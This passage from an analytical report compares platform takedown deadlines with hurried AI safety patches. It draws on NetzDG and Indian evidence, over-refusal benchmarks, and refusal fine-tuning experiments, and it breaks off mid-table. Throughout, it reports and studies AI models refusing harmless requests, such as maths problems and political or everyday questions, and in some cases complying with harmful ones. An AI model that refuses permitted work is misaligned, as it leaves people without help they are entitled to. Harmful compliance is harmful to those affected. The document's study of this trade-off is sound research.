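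The simulated network had about 10,000 accounts, with follower links based on real Twitter data. At each step, a user could post something, reshare something from their feed or do nothing, and users preferred to reshare posts that were appealing, recent and popular. About 1% of new posts were illegal. For an average delay of τ, the platform deleted each illegal post with probability 1 − e^(−1/τ) at every step, and the post then vanished from all feeds. The team compared 70 runs with removal against 70 without, using three measures:

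- prevalence, the average share of a user's feed that is illegal
- impressions, the number of times users see illegal posts
- reach, the number of different users who see at least one

When the average delay was under nine hours, removing illegal posts cut their prevalence, reach and impressions by roughly 95–100%. With an average delay of one day, removal cut reach and impressions by only about 60%. Beyond about 46 days, it made almost no difference to prevalence. On these figures, most platforms delete illegal posts after nearly everyone who would see them already has.

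The simulation contains no wrongful removals, so it measures the benefit of speed but none of the harm. It also assumes that illegal posts are as appealing and as easy to detect as legal ones. If illegal posts are more engaging, the simulation underestimates the harm from delay. Another weakness is that the platforms label more than 99% of the content they moderate as breaking their terms of service, without recording whether it is illegal.

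A bigger problem with using these results to defend a takedown window is that the delays are counted from posting, while the legal clock starts when somebody notifies the platform. Most platforms already report a median response of under 24 hours after notice, so much of the delay probably occurs before anyone flags the post. A 48-hour or even a 3-hour window would not shorten that part of the delay.

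Truong and colleagues do not recommend tight deadlines for every case. They argue, but did not measure, that short deadlines leave too little time to check whether a post is lawful and that fines encourage over-removal. They suggest that platforms immediately remove only obviously unlawful posts and make doubtful ones less visible while reviewing them. When France's Constitutional Council struck down the Avia law in 2020, it similarly objected that judging whether content is unlawful often takes a proper assessment and that the law's deadline left platforms no time to wait for a judge's decision.

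These results come from a simulation of social media and apply only partly to chatbots. A chatbot's answer normally goes to one person, who may never share it. If 40 people a day each get a faulty chatbot to write a phishing email, a ten-day delay produces about 400 phishing emails, and the tenth day does as much damage as the first. The harm could grow faster if someone publishes a way around the safeguards, or if an image generator is built into a social network. Most other faults probably have no equivalent of the nine-hour mark after which a patch loses much of its value.

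### When is a hasty patch better than none?

A developer can often ship a quick patch now and replace it with a better one later. The quick patch is then worth shipping if, on each day it is in use, the harm it prevents outweighs the harmless requests it blocks.

The table compares the two filters described above with having no filter, for a million requests of which 1,000 are harmful. Each wrongful refusal counts as one unit of harm and each harmful answer as 50.

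| Filter | Harmful requests stopped | Harmless requests blocked | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, 5% missed | 950 | 9,250 | +38,000 |
| Hurried, 5% missed | 950 | 87,600 | −40,000 |
| Careful, threshold set by costs | 895 | 3,000 | +42,000 |
| Hurried, threshold set by costs | 692 | 6,200 | +28,000 |

The hurried filter does more harm than good if it must catch 95% of harmful requests. With a less aggressive threshold, the same filter provides about two thirds of the best available benefit. If these numbers were right, a developer with two days should ship the hurried filter, let it miss almost a third of harmful requests, and keep working on the careful one. A regulation requiring a 95% catch rate within two days would prevent this.

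Whether the hurried filter is worthwhile depends heavily on the type of harm. The version that misses 5% of harmful requests blocks about 92 harmless requests for each harmful one it stops, so it is worthwhile only if a harmful answer is more than about 92 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. Usable instructions for a nerve agent surely exceed that threshold by far, while a rude joke probably falls below it.

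The calculation also assumes that the careful filter is finished on schedule. If the engineers who would have built it spend their time maintaining the quick one, or if nobody removes the quick one afterwards, the wrongful refusals can continue for months, even after the emergency has passed.

### Do safer models have to refuse more?

A developer who has time to improve the system can reduce both errors with a better filter or a better-trained model, and so doesn't have to accept more of one to get less of the other. Comparisons show that models differ in how well they avoid both.

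The May 2026 audit by Al Hasan and Biswas covers 21 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The researchers gave each model the prompts from OR-Bench and XSTest, along with roughly 251,000 statements about 13 demographic groups (half of them toxic) and 7,201 harmless prompts derived from Wikipedia. The two judge models labelled the resulting 7.1 million answers as refusals, safe answers or unsafe answers.

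The clearest contrasts come from OR-Bench, which in this audit included 655 harmful prompts. The last column of the table applies the two-curve model to the published rates by adding the distances from the threshold to the two peaks. This is only a rough guide because a chatbot doesn't literally score each request.

| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance | Implied separation |
|---|---|---|---|
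| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% | 4.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% | 3.3 |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% | 1.4 |

Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-7B seem to distinguish harmful from harmless requests similarly well, but they have very different thresholds for refusing. Llama refused a request for help with a website about "debatable content" and free speech, while DeepSeek gave unsafe answers to almost a third of the harmful prompts. Qwen-2.5-7B did well on both measures. Airavata, an Indian model, did badly on both, so its many refusals did not make it safe. Llama gave only about two harmful answers and Qwen about one, so estimates of how well these two models distinguish harmful from harmless requests are especially uncertain.

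Across the 21 models, the correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance was −0.032, which is essentially zero. That result depends a lot on one model, Airavata. Leaving it out of the published OR-Bench results changes the correlation to about −0.38, meaning that models that refused more harmless prompts tended to comply with fewer harmful ones. With so few models, even this could be due to chance. The rank correlation, which limits the influence of one extreme case, is about −0.3 with Airavata included. This is still much weaker than the trade-off that Cui and colleagues found across their 32 models in 2024. Unreliable labels may also have weakened the measured correlation, since the two judges often disagreed about harmful compliance and random errors pull a correlation towards zero.

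Even a correlation of zero between the two error rates wouldn't show that a developer can lower one model's threshold without increasing either of them. A student who has to hurry through an exam will make more mistakes than usual, even if the students who finish fastest make fewer mistakes than slower ones because they know the subject better. Models also differ in both quality and threshold. Differences in quality make the two error rates rise and fall together, as with Qwen and Airavata, while differences in threshold make them move in opposite directions, as with Llama and DeepSeek. Across a group of models, these effects can cancel out and leave no correlation, even if every model faces a strict trade-off.

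A developer may first make a model more cautious and later recover the lost helpfulness, if there is time for another revision. Changes between successive versions of Qwen and Llama are consistent with this. From Qwen-1.5-7B to Qwen-2-7B, harmful compliance on OR-Bench fell from 4.30% to 0.33%, while over-refusal rose from 0.85% to 2.91%. In Qwen-2.5-7B, over-refusal fell back to 0.80% and harmful compliance stayed low. From Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, over-refusal fell from 11.12% to 3.67%, with no clear change in harmful compliance. These versions differ in much more than their safety training, so the comparison can't isolate its effect.

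### The same model with and without a safety prompt

A better test of the trade-off would keep the model the same and change only how cautious it is. Anthropic published a test close to this in September 2026. It tested four models through the API, first with no system prompt and then with the claude.ai system prompt, which includes safety instructions. The harmful and harmless requests covered the same 16 policy areas in seven languages. In the table, harmful compliance is the share of harmful requests that did not get a harmless response.

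| Model | Harmful compliance, no prompt | Harmful compliance, claude.ai | Over-refusal, no prompt | Over-refusal, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

All four models complied with fewer harmful requests and refused more harmless ones when they had the prompt. So the trade-off is visible within each of these models, even though it nearly disappears in the comparison between models.

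If one sensitive request in a thousand is harmful, the prompt causes about 70 wrongful refusals for each harmful answer it prevents in Fable 5.1, and about 375 in Sonnet 5. If one in a hundred is harmful, the figures are about 7 and 37. If a harmful answer is 50 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, the prompt would be worth using in all four models at the higher rate of harmful requests and in none of them at the lower rate. A developer therefore needs to know roughly how common harmful requests are to judge whether a patch like this is an improvement.

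These figures are probably too low, because Anthropic grades answers to the harmful requests strictly. Many of the answers it counted against Fable 5.1 discouraged drug use but included practical details, for example on making an injection safer. If some of those answers were harmless, the prompt prevented less harm than the table suggests. The system prompt also contains instructions unrelated to safety, so adding it isn't exactly the same as moving a threshold.

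With the prompt, Fable 5.1 had almost the same harmful compliance rate as Fable 5 but a lower over-refusal rate. Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifiers caught all of the harmful examples in Anthropic's test and blocked much less defensive coding work than Fable 5's, though still more than Opus 5's.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also describes a "Pareto improvement" over the company's earlier models, meaning that Astra handles harmful requests more safely and refuses fewer harmless ones. OpenAI built its main safety benchmarks around cases that its existing models had handled poorly, so the comparison may overstate a newer model's improvement. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, which covers a model that Google has since replaced, reports safety scores as changes from the previous version, so readers can't work out either error rate from them.

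In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests of its coding tool, Claude Code, the newer Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. The cybersecurity safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much "potentially harmful" activity as those on earlier models. OpenAI acknowledges that this can obstruct harmless users and lets them retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. The retry option makes each wrongful block less harmful, so by the cost rule it also justifies a lower threshold for blocking.

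Developers can also vary a model's caution by user. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more readily when the company has flagged a user as potentially high-risk. A flag raises the estimated probability that the user's borderline requests are harmful, so the model can refuse them without becoming stricter with everyone else. But this only works if the company already has a reliable way to decide whom to flag, which is difficult to build in two days.

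## Do short takedown windows make platforms remove lawful content?

Online platforms have worked under laws with fixed takedown windows for more than a decade, so there is much more evidence about how they respond to deadlines than about how AI developers do. Platforms remove lawful content under these laws, but it is harder to tell whether they would remove less if they had more time. The laws combine deadlines with fines or legal liability, and outsiders usually can't see who deleted a post or why.

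Platforms also have good reasons to delete some lawful content. Most spam is legal, for example. Over-removal means deleting something that is both lawful and within the platform's own rules, but most studies check only whether it was lawful.

### What platforms do with bad complaints

The most direct test is to send a platform a complaint that it should reject. Dara (2011) did this in *Intermediary Liability in India*, soon after India gave online services 36 hours to disable unlawful content after a complaint. A service that failed to act risked losing its legal immunity. Dara sent flawed complaints to seven prominent services, and six removed the content.

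| Service | Target of the complaint | Result | When Dara saw a reply or removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine A | Three gambling-related websites | Removed every page of all three | 5 days |
| News site B | One reader's comment | Deleted all 15 comments under the article | About 3 days |
| News site C | One reader's comment | Deleted it and seven others | About 2 days |
| Web portal D | The same three websites | Rejected the complaint, but the sites vanished | Not stated |
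| Search engine E | The same three websites | Removed them | 7 days |
| Online shop F | A brand of diapers | Refused | Within 36 hours |
| News site G | Two comments, one of them Dara's own | Deleted both | 12 days |

The two news sites that deleted extra comments evidently didn't judge each comment separately. Site B deleted one that merely asked whether students or thugs posing as students were behind the violence at a university. Site C replied that its own article about gambling was "in no way illegal or disparaging", but it deleted readers' arguments for and against legalising gambling. It seems to have reserved its legal effort for the content it valued most.

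Search engine A argued that the rules didn't apply to search engines but removed the websites anyway. It had indexed more than 2,000 pages from each site. Two of the sites had sections for games of skill such as chess, and the third published papers on the mathematics of gambling. Only the online shop refused to comply. Dara had claimed the diapers could "harm minors" by causing rashes, and the shop's lawyers called the complaint frivolous.

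Dara argued that services comply mechanically when they must make legal judgments quickly and with few facts. The timings only partly support this. Dara noticed every removal with a recorded time after the 36-hour deadline had passed, while the one firm refusal came before it. Some services may have deleted the content before Dara noticed, but a service that takes a week is probably not rushing to meet a 36-hour deadline. The removals could be explained just as well by fear of liability, by vague rules that banned "disparaging" content without defining it, or by the lack of any penalty for removing too much.

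The experiment was also small. Dara chose the seven services without random sampling and had no comparison group with a longer deadline. Two of the three gambling websites offered real online gambling, which may have been illegal in India, so removing them wasn't clearly a mistake. Portal D may have only displayed search results supplied by E, in which case only five of the seven services complied. *Intermediary Liability in India* says the research came from a fellowship that the Centre for Internet & Society ran with Google India. Google has an obvious interest in lighter liability.

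A German test measured how often platforms left illegal content up, the opposite error to removing lawful content. In 2016 and early 2017, before the German takedown law NetzDG took effect, the youth protection monitor Jugendschutz.net reported content it considered illegal to YouTube, Facebook and Twitter. *Germany's NetzDG* (Echikson and Knodt, 2018) reports that YouTube removed 90% of the roughly 200 items it received, Facebook 39% and Twitter 1%. The justice minister used these results to argue for the law.

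Together, the two tests show that platforms can delete harmless comments and ignore reports of illegal ones. But the tests took place in different countries, years and legal systems. A better experiment would report both lawful and unlawful posts to the same platform, like a paired test set for a chatbot.

### Which comments disappear?

Another approach is to record which comments disappear. *Preventing “Torrents of Hate” or Stifling Free Expression Online* (The Future of Free Speech, 2024) covers 60 of the largest Facebook pages and YouTube channels belonging to media outlets and politicians in France, Germany and Sweden. Researchers checked the comments under recent posts every eight or ten minutes for two weeks in summer 2023. Of about 1.28 million comments, 43,497 disappeared.

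Legal experts then examined 1,000 deleted comments from each platform in France and Germany, and all of the roughly 800 deleted comments from each platform in Sweden. The last column of the table multiplies the published deletion rate by the share of deleted comments that were lawful, to show what share of all comments were lawful but deleted.

| | Comments deleted | Share of deleted comments that were lawful | Lawful deletions per 1,000 comments |
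|---|---|---|---|
| **Facebook, Germany** | 0.58% | 99.7% | 5.8 |
| **Facebook, France** | 1.19% | 92.1% | 11.0 |
| **Facebook, Sweden** | 0.46% | 94.6% | 4.4 |
| **YouTube, Germany** | 11.46% | 98.9% | 113.3 |
| **YouTube, France** | 7.23% | 87.5% | 63.3 |
| **YouTube, Sweden** | 4.07% | 94.6% | 38.5 |

On both platforms, Germany had the highest share of lawful comments among those deleted. The Future of Free Speech, a think tank that campaigns for free expression, suggests that NetzDG may have caused this by making platforms delete more lawful comments to avoid fines. The YouTube figures fit that explanation, since lawful comments disappeared more often in Germany than in France or Sweden, which had no such law in force. The Facebook figures don't fit it well, because lawful comments disappeared about half as often from the German pages as from the French ones.

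The countries also differed in other ways. Police killed a 17-year-old, Nahel Merzouk, during the French fortnight, and the riots that followed probably made the comments angrier. The German YouTube channels included Deutsche Welle, a state-owned broadcaster that often publishes in English for viewers abroad. In Sweden, several large media outlets had closed their YouTube comments, so smaller and more alternative outlets took their place.

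Denmark had no equivalent of NetzDG when researchers ran a similar study there of five media pages on Facebook, published in 2020. About 6.2% of the comments were deleted, and only 1.1% of those were illegal, the same share as among the deleted German YouTube comments. Nearly all the comments that a platform or page deletes can therefore be lawful even without a takedown window.

A bigger problem is that the researchers couldn't tell whether the platform, the people running the page, or the commenter had deleted a comment. One of the deleted Swedish comments was a woman's complaint that she had to give birth with no pain relief except nitrous oxide. She may have deleted it herself because she no longer wanted to share it. NetzDG's deadline applied to Facebook, not to her or the newspaper whose page she was reading.

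A platform may remove a post without receiving a complaint that would start the legal deadline. Meta, which owns Facebook, reported that it had itself found between 88.8% and 94.8% of the content it acted on from April to September 2023. A 24-hour window for answering complaints can't have rushed decisions that began without a complaint, though fines could still encourage a company to search for illegal posts more aggressively.

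Many of the deleted comments probably broke a platform's or page's own rules. Spam made up 29.5% of deleted comments on the Swedish Facebook pages, though none on the French YouTube channels. Others were insults, or hateful remarks that fell short of a crime. The most likely cases of over-removal are the "general expressions of opinion", which attacked no one and made up 56.2% to 83.2% of deletions. But only a quarter of the pages and channels published their moderation rules, so outsiders often can't tell whether one of these opinions broke a rule.

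The Future of Free Speech suggests that removing too much lawful content may be a bigger problem than leaving illegal content online, but its data can't support that comparison because the legal experts read only deleted comments and don't know how many illegal ones remained. The study also left out intimate images and child sexual abuse material, so its results are a poor guide to laws such as the US Take It Down Act.

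### What companies reported under NetzDG

The best-known evidence against over-removal comes from the companies themselves. NetzDG required large social networks to publish reports on complaints every six months. Echikson and Knodt examined the first reports, which covered January to June 2018, and interviewed regulators, companies and campaigners. The Counter Extremism Project, which works against online extremism, supported their study.

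| | Items reported | Removed | Removals within 24 hours | Staff handling NetzDG complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Facebook** | 1,704 | 21.2% | 76.4% | 65 |
| **YouTube** | 214,827 | 27.1% | 93.0% | About 100 |
| **Twitter** | 264,818 | 10.8% | 93.8% | About 50 |

(Echikson and Knodt print YouTube's total as 241,827, apparently with two digits swapped. The lower figure comes from Heldt (2019), in *Reading between the lines and the numbers*, and matches their removal rate.)

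Echikson and Knodt concluded that NetzDG had not forced platforms to "take down, ask later". The companies rejected most complaints, even though they faced no fine for deleting a lawful post. Echikson and Knodt also found little press coverage of doubtful removals after the first days of January, when Twitter suspended the satirical magazine *Titanic* for mocking a far-right politician's post. But press coverage is weak evidence, because few newspapers will notice when an ordinary person's comment disappears.

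Their figures also show roughly how much time staff had for each decision. If staff worked eight-hour days for about 130 days, Twitter's team had around 12 minutes for each reported item and YouTube's had nearly half an hour. Facebook's team handled fewer than five items per person per month and consulted outside lawyers 54 times. Twitter had the least time per item and removed the smallest share. Three companies are too few to establish a pattern, but a company that hires enough people can evidently meet a short legal deadline without rushing its decisions.

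In 2020 Germany's justice minister, Christine Lambrecht, said there was no evidence that the Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) had led platforms to block lawful content. Mchangama, Alkiviadou and Mendiratta (2021) report her statement in *Rushing to Judgment*, but object that the removals reported under NetzDG are only a small part of what platforms delete.

Heldt explains that when someone complained under NetzDG, the platforms first checked whether the post broke their own community guidelines. If it did, they deleted it worldwide. They applied German criminal law only to posts that passed this check, and blocked the illegal ones in Germany. Facebook therefore blocked just 74 items in Germany for incitement to hatred in six months, while it removed about six million worldwide under its own hate-speech rules.

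The number of complaints also depended heavily on how easy it was to complain. YouTube and Twitter put a NetzDG option in the menu next to each post. Facebook put its form behind a link near the company's legal information and warned users that false statements might be punishable. Facebook had more users than either of the others but received 886 complaints, covering the 1,704 items in the table. Heldt concluded that the reports were too uneven to show the law's effect, although she saw no sign in them of the mass removals critics had feared.

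The law can also influence a platform's own rules. A company that wants to avoid fines could broaden its community guidelines to cover everything that might be illegal in Germany, and then delete more posts everywhere. The extra deletions wouldn't be counted as removals under German law. Mchangama and colleagues note that Facebook widened its definition of hate speech in 2020 amid growing political pressure. They don't show that NetzDG caused the change, and Facebook had many other critics at the time.

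Twitter's removals under NetzDG also rose, from 28,645 in the first half of 2018 to 122,302 in the first half of 2020. The takedown window was the same in both periods, so its length can't explain the increase. Users may have complained more or posted worse content, or reviewers may have become stricter.

NetzDG may well have had benefits. Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2024), as cited in *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026), associated the law with fewer hateful posts and hate crimes in Germany. This is a reason to care about enforcement, but it doesn't show how many lawful posts platforms also removed.

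### Why both sides can be right

A platform with a low removal rate may still remove many lawful posts or leave many illegal ones online. Twitter removed 28,645 of the posts reported to it in early 2018, or 10.8%. If 5% of the reported posts were illegal, or about 13,200, then at least 15,400 of the removed posts, more than half, were lawful. If 20% were illegal, or about 53,000, every removal could have been correct, but Twitter would still have left at least 24,300 illegal posts online.

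The removal rate also depends on who complains. In an EU monitoring exercise in late 2017, Facebook, Twitter and YouTube removed all of the slightly more than 200 posts that two expert German organisations reported. Echikson and Knodt mention the worry that the platforms had stopped checking, but expert reports are also more likely to be right than complaints from an angry public. Someone would have to read the posts to determine which explanation is correct.

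The lawful share of deleted comments is just as hard to interpret. If illegal comments are rare and a platform also deletes spam and insults, most of its deletions will be lawful however carefully it works. On the German Facebook pages, the deleted comments that the experts judged illegal were about two in every 100,000 comments, so if a platform deleted only those and a modest amount of spam, nearly all its deletions would be lawful.

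German courts have disagreed about whether platforms may delete lawful posts under their own rules. In August 2018, a Munich court ruled that Facebook could not delete posts that were legal in Germany, while a Dresden court ruled that it could delete hate speech even when the speech was lawful. A researcher who agreed with the Munich court would count many more wrongful removals in the same set of posts than one who agreed with the Dresden court.

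The evidence suggests that platforms, page owners and users together delete a lot of lawful comments. The first NetzDG reports contain no sign that platforms deleted whatever people complained about. Neither finding shows how many removals were careless.

### Is it the deadline or the fine?

None of these studies compares short and long windows under the same penalty. Germany introduced its deadlines and fines together, and every service in Dara's experiment had the same 36 hours. Even if NetzDG did cause over-removal, lawmakers couldn't tell from this evidence whether to extend the deadline or reduce the fine.

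Mchangama and colleagues compare the deadline with the time courts need. They asked five European governments how long hate-speech prosecutions took, but only Denmark and the UK supplied data. For the other three countries, they used cases that had reached the European Court of Human Rights. German cases took about 679 days on average from the alleged offence to the first judgment, French cases 421 and Austrian cases 1,274. Danish cases took 601 days from the complaint. The UK average was 35 days, counted from the first court hearing.

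A platform with 24 hours can't do what a criminal court does, but much of the court's time goes on investigating, waiting for a hearing and protecting the defendant's rights, since a conviction can mean prison. A judge might need only an afternoon to decide whether the words themselves were illegal. Cases that reach the European Court are also probably harder than most. Mchangama and colleagues call their comparison "indicative". It gives a reason to expect mistakes under short deadlines, but it doesn't measure them.

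Germany's switch from NetzDG to the Digital Services Act in 2024 is a better test, because it ended the fixed deadlines but kept the possibility of large fines. If the deadlines had been causing over-removal, platforms should have removed lawful comments less often after the switch. The Future of Free Speech has suggested repeating its study under the new law. A fall in deletions in Germany without a similar fall elsewhere would be fairly persuasive evidence that the deadlines were a cause.

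Truong and colleagues report that platforms removed 80% of illegal content within 24 hours in Germany and Austria in 2022, when both countries had fixed deadlines. In 2024, without those deadlines, most platforms still reported a median response time of under 24 hours after notice. The two measures differ, so platforms may have slowed somewhat, but they evidently don't need a fixed deadline to respond within a day. Neither figure shows how many lawful posts platforms removed.

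India's amendments of February 2026 could provide an even better test, because they shortened deadlines for services that already risked losing their immunity. The two-hour limit for complaints about intimate images is more useful to study than the three-hour limit for official orders, because a wrongful removal under an official order will often be the fault of whoever wrote it. Researchers could look for an increase in wrongful removals, ideally by comparing successful appeals before and after the change.

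Dara's results make over-removal under the new Indian limits plausible, but this is a prediction. The experiment is 15 years old and used complaints from a private person rather than official orders. A two-hour limit could also lead platforms to hire more reviewers, as they did in Germany, or to automate the decision.

The evidence on the EU's one-hour rule for terrorist content is also indirect. When the rule was still a proposal, Echikson and Knodt predicted, based on experience with NetzDG, that platforms could meet it without unnecessary disruption. That was optimistic, since almost a quarter of Facebook's NetzDG removals had taken more than 24 hours. But the one-hour rule covers only official orders, which leave the platform much less to decide.

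In Truong and colleagues' 2024 data, TikTok took an average of eight days to remove content that it labelled as terrorism. Most of that time may have passed before any official order, so the delay doesn't show that TikTok broke the one-hour rule. An evaluation of whether the rule causes over-removal would have to check whether the orders were correct and whether platforms removed more than the orders required.

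### From deleting a post to patching a model

These findings all come from platforms, so applying them to AI models requires some guesswork. The incentives are probably the most similar part. An Indian news site deleted 15 comments when it could have judged one, and an AI developer that fears a fine may likewise block a whole subject because that is easier than separating the dangerous questions from the harmless ones. The percentages can't be applied to AI models, because a finding that 99.7% of deleted comments were lawful doesn't measure how often a chatbot refuses a harmless question.

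Wrongful takedowns and wrongful refusals also differ in scale. A takedown usually affects one item and perhaps its copies, while a safety patch affects every later request. Twitter's reviewers removed 28,645 items under NetzDG in half a year. If a chatbot received 100 million harmless requests a day and a new filter wrongly blocked one in 10,000, it would block 30,000 harmless requests in three days, which is more than all of Twitter's removals in that half-year, correct or not.

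People also have fewer ways to challenge a chatbot's refusal than the removal of a post. Someone whose post is removed can often complain to the platform, and several users in Germany have gone to court. But one website in Dara's experiment learned of its removal only when Dara got in touch, and India's rules gave it no way to have its pages restored. Chatbot users usually have no comparable appeal, and they rarely learn that a recent patch caused the refusal. With Fable 5's original hidden safeguards, users couldn't even tell that a safeguard had affected the answer.

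A nurse who gets a refusal from a chatbot can reword the question or ask another chatbot within seconds. This makes many wrongful refusals less harmful than a wrongful takedown, though it doesn't help someone who assumes the first refusal was correct. A platform can correct a wrongful takedown by restoring one post, but a developer has to change the filter or the model to correct a wrongful refusal, which may let some harmful requests through again.

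The reassuring part of the NetzDG evidence applies poorly to AI models. A reviewer only needs to understand a post that already exists. Twelve minutes may be enough to judge an insulting tweet, and a company can meet a 24-hour deadline by hiring more reviewers. A developer has to anticipate requests that nobody has sent yet, and building a classifier that can tell insults from discussions of insults takes far longer than twelve minutes. Extra staff can help write test questions and training examples, but retraining a model and checking the result still takes time.

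The closest platform equivalent of a safety patch is a change to the community guidelines or to an automatic filter, since it affects every later post. The NetzDG reports contain the least information about this kind of change. A platform could have responded to the law by making its filters stricter, and the resulting deletions would have looked like ordinary enforcement of the platform's own rules.

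Over-refusal in models is easier to study than comment removal on platforms. Researchers studying deleted comments had to record more than a million comments and keep checking which had vanished, and they still couldn't find out who had deleted them. Researchers can ask a model the same thousand harmless questions before and after a patch and count the new refusals. They can also build a hasty patch and a careful one, apply each to a copy of the same model, and measure the difference without waiting for a government to set a deadline.

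## How does hurried refusal training spread to harmless requests?

Refusal fine-tuning works because models generalise. After training on a few hundred refusals, a model also refuses harmful requests that weren't in the training data. The same tendency can make it refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

Researchers have compared refusal training with and without the parts that a hurried developer might leave out, such as examples of harmless requests, but they did not vary how much time developers had. The link between deadlines and over-refusal is therefore an inference, and it holds only if haste makes developers leave those parts out.

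### From a list of requests to a model that refuses

A developer who wants a model to refuse something usually goes through four steps:

1. Collect harmful requests, for example from testers who tried to make the model misbehave.
2. Write a refusal for each request, or have another model write it.
3. Mix in ordinary requests with helpful answers, so that the model stays useful.
4. Train the model to make each of these responses more probable.

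Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the quantity that training minimises as:

loss = α × Σ −log P(refusal | harmful request) + (1 − α) × Σ −log P(answer | harmless request)

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the refusals get in training. At α = 1, training never rewards the model for answering anyone.

The training run can be short. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* that fine-tuning took about four hours in experiments that mainly used a model with one billion parameters. Commercial models are much larger, but their developers also have far more hardware. A tight deadline probably puts more pressure on collecting data and testing the result than on training.

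An early experiment showed that the amount of refusal data matters. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) added between 100 and 2,000 harmful instructions, mostly paired with refusals written by GPT-3.5, to 20,000 ordinary instructions. They trained two sizes of Meta's first LLaMA model and Falcon. Without these added examples, the smaller LLaMA gave unsafe responses to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Adding 500 to 1,000 of them made its responses substantially less harmful.

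With 2,000 examples, the same model responded overcautiously to more than half of 50 harmless questions from an early version of XSTest, such as where to shoot a photo. Its scores on standard knowledge tests barely changed, so those tests would not have revealed the problem.

### A patch for one topic

The closest published experiment to a narrow safety patch is in *Safety for Whom?* (2026). López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues wanted Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, to refuse requests for propaganda and targeted persuasion while still answering factual questions about politics. In one run, they trained it on about 40,000 harmful political requests paired with refusals and included no harmless examples.

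| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful political requests refused** | 9.47% | 84.75% |
| **Unsafe responses on three general safety tests** | 26.26% | 0.14% |
| **Harmless XSTest questions refused** | 2% | 74% |

Training the model to refuse certain political requests also made it safer on subjects far from politics, but its refusals on XSTest's 250 harmless questions rose from 5 to 185. The model still failed to refuse about 15% of new political requests of the kind it had been trained to refuse.

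Developers would rarely leave out harmless examples altogether, so 74% is closer to a worst case than to a forecast. When the team added about 5,000 harmless requests, each a close counterpart of a harmful one, over-refusal on a separate set of matched pairs fell from 32.94% to 4.16%. Refusals of the harmful requests in those pairs also fell, from 91.88% to 87.72%. This is a real loss of protection, because the share of harmful requests that the model didn't refuse rose by half, from about 8% to 12%.

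### Harmless cues that become refusal triggers

A model trained to refuse propaganda may also refuse questions about killing weeds. Xue and colleagues argue that this happens because a harmful request usually contains plenty of harmless material, and training teaches the model to associate all of it with refusal. One of their examples is a request for help making a fake testimonial video, with actors posing as real customers. Asking for help, making a video and promoting a product are all harmless, but each can become a refusal trigger.

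To test this, researchers had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from each training request and keep the rest. For example, a request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one about retrieving the documents legally and securely. A version of Llama 3 modified to refuse very little refused 3.6% of these cleaned-up requests before training and all of them after training on refusals alone. When ordinary examples made up 80% of the weight in the loss, it still refused 71%. The model refused less often as the rewritten requests became less like the originals, which fits the theory.

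The remedy is to pair the cleaned-up requests with helpful answers and add these pairs to the training data. Xue and colleagues compared 248 such pairs with roughly 22,000 general examples from Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions. The table shows the results for the modified Llama 3.

| | Before training | Refusals + Alpaca | Refusals + matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Everyday requests refused (Koala)** | 5% | 57% | 21% |
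| **School maths problems refused (GSM8K)** | 0% | 96% | 1% |
| **Hard OR-Bench prompts refused** | 17% | 99.9% | 59% |
| **Harmful requests not refused (SORRY-Bench)** | 86% | 1.4% | 8% |

The matched examples worked far better even though there were far fewer of them, but they also led the model to refuse fewer harmful requests. The paper's text says they brought refusals below the starting level, but no refusal rate in this experiment fell below it. A modified Qwen model showed the same pattern.

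The Alpaca result is extreme and probably exaggerates the danger in practice, since any developer would notice a chatbot that refuses arithmetic. The team also counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, which can mislabel answers. A more convincing comparison used matched examples that GPT-4o had rewritten to be less similar to the harmful requests. With the least similar versions, the refusal rate on everyday requests rose from 21% to 60%, and the share of harmful requests that got through fell from 8% to about 4%. Harmless examples therefore seem to reduce over-refusal most when they closely resemble the harmful ones, but they also let more harmful requests through.

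### Refusals spread early in training

A model can become more likely to refuse harmless requests before a developer sees it refuse one. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, trained two Qwen2.5 models and Llama-3-8B on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 harmful requests with refusals. They added up the probabilities that the smallest model gave to a list of stock refusals. In the early and middle stages of training, the total reached about 10% for a harmless request to describe how a hurricane forms. The model might still describe the hurricane, but a small change in wording could make it refuse.

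Their explanation uses gradients. A gradient is the direction in which a small change to the model's weights would most increase some quantity, in this case the probability of refusing. In simplified form, if the model takes one small training step towards refusing request x, the effect on another request x′ is:

change in log P(refusal | x′) ≈ η × g(x′) · g(x)

Here η is the size of the step, and g(x) and g(x′) are the gradients for the two requests. Learning to refuse x also makes the model more likely to refuse x′ if the gradients point the same way, but doesn't change how likely it is to refuse x′ if they are at right angles. Lu and colleagues found that harmful requests and harmless lookalikes had similar gradients throughout training, but they measured only 25 prompts of each kind.

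They then added a stage, before the refusal training, that pushes apart the model's internal representations of harmful and harmless-looking requests. It used 500 harmful requests and XSTest's 250 harmless questions. A simpler alternative put harmless XSTest questions straight into the refusal training data. The table compares both with standard training, using 1,319 harmless OR-Bench prompts and 938 harmful prompts from five other tests.

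| | Qwen2.5-7B: over-refusal | Qwen2.5-7B: harmful compliance | Llama-3-8B: over-refusal | Llama-3-8B: harmful compliance |
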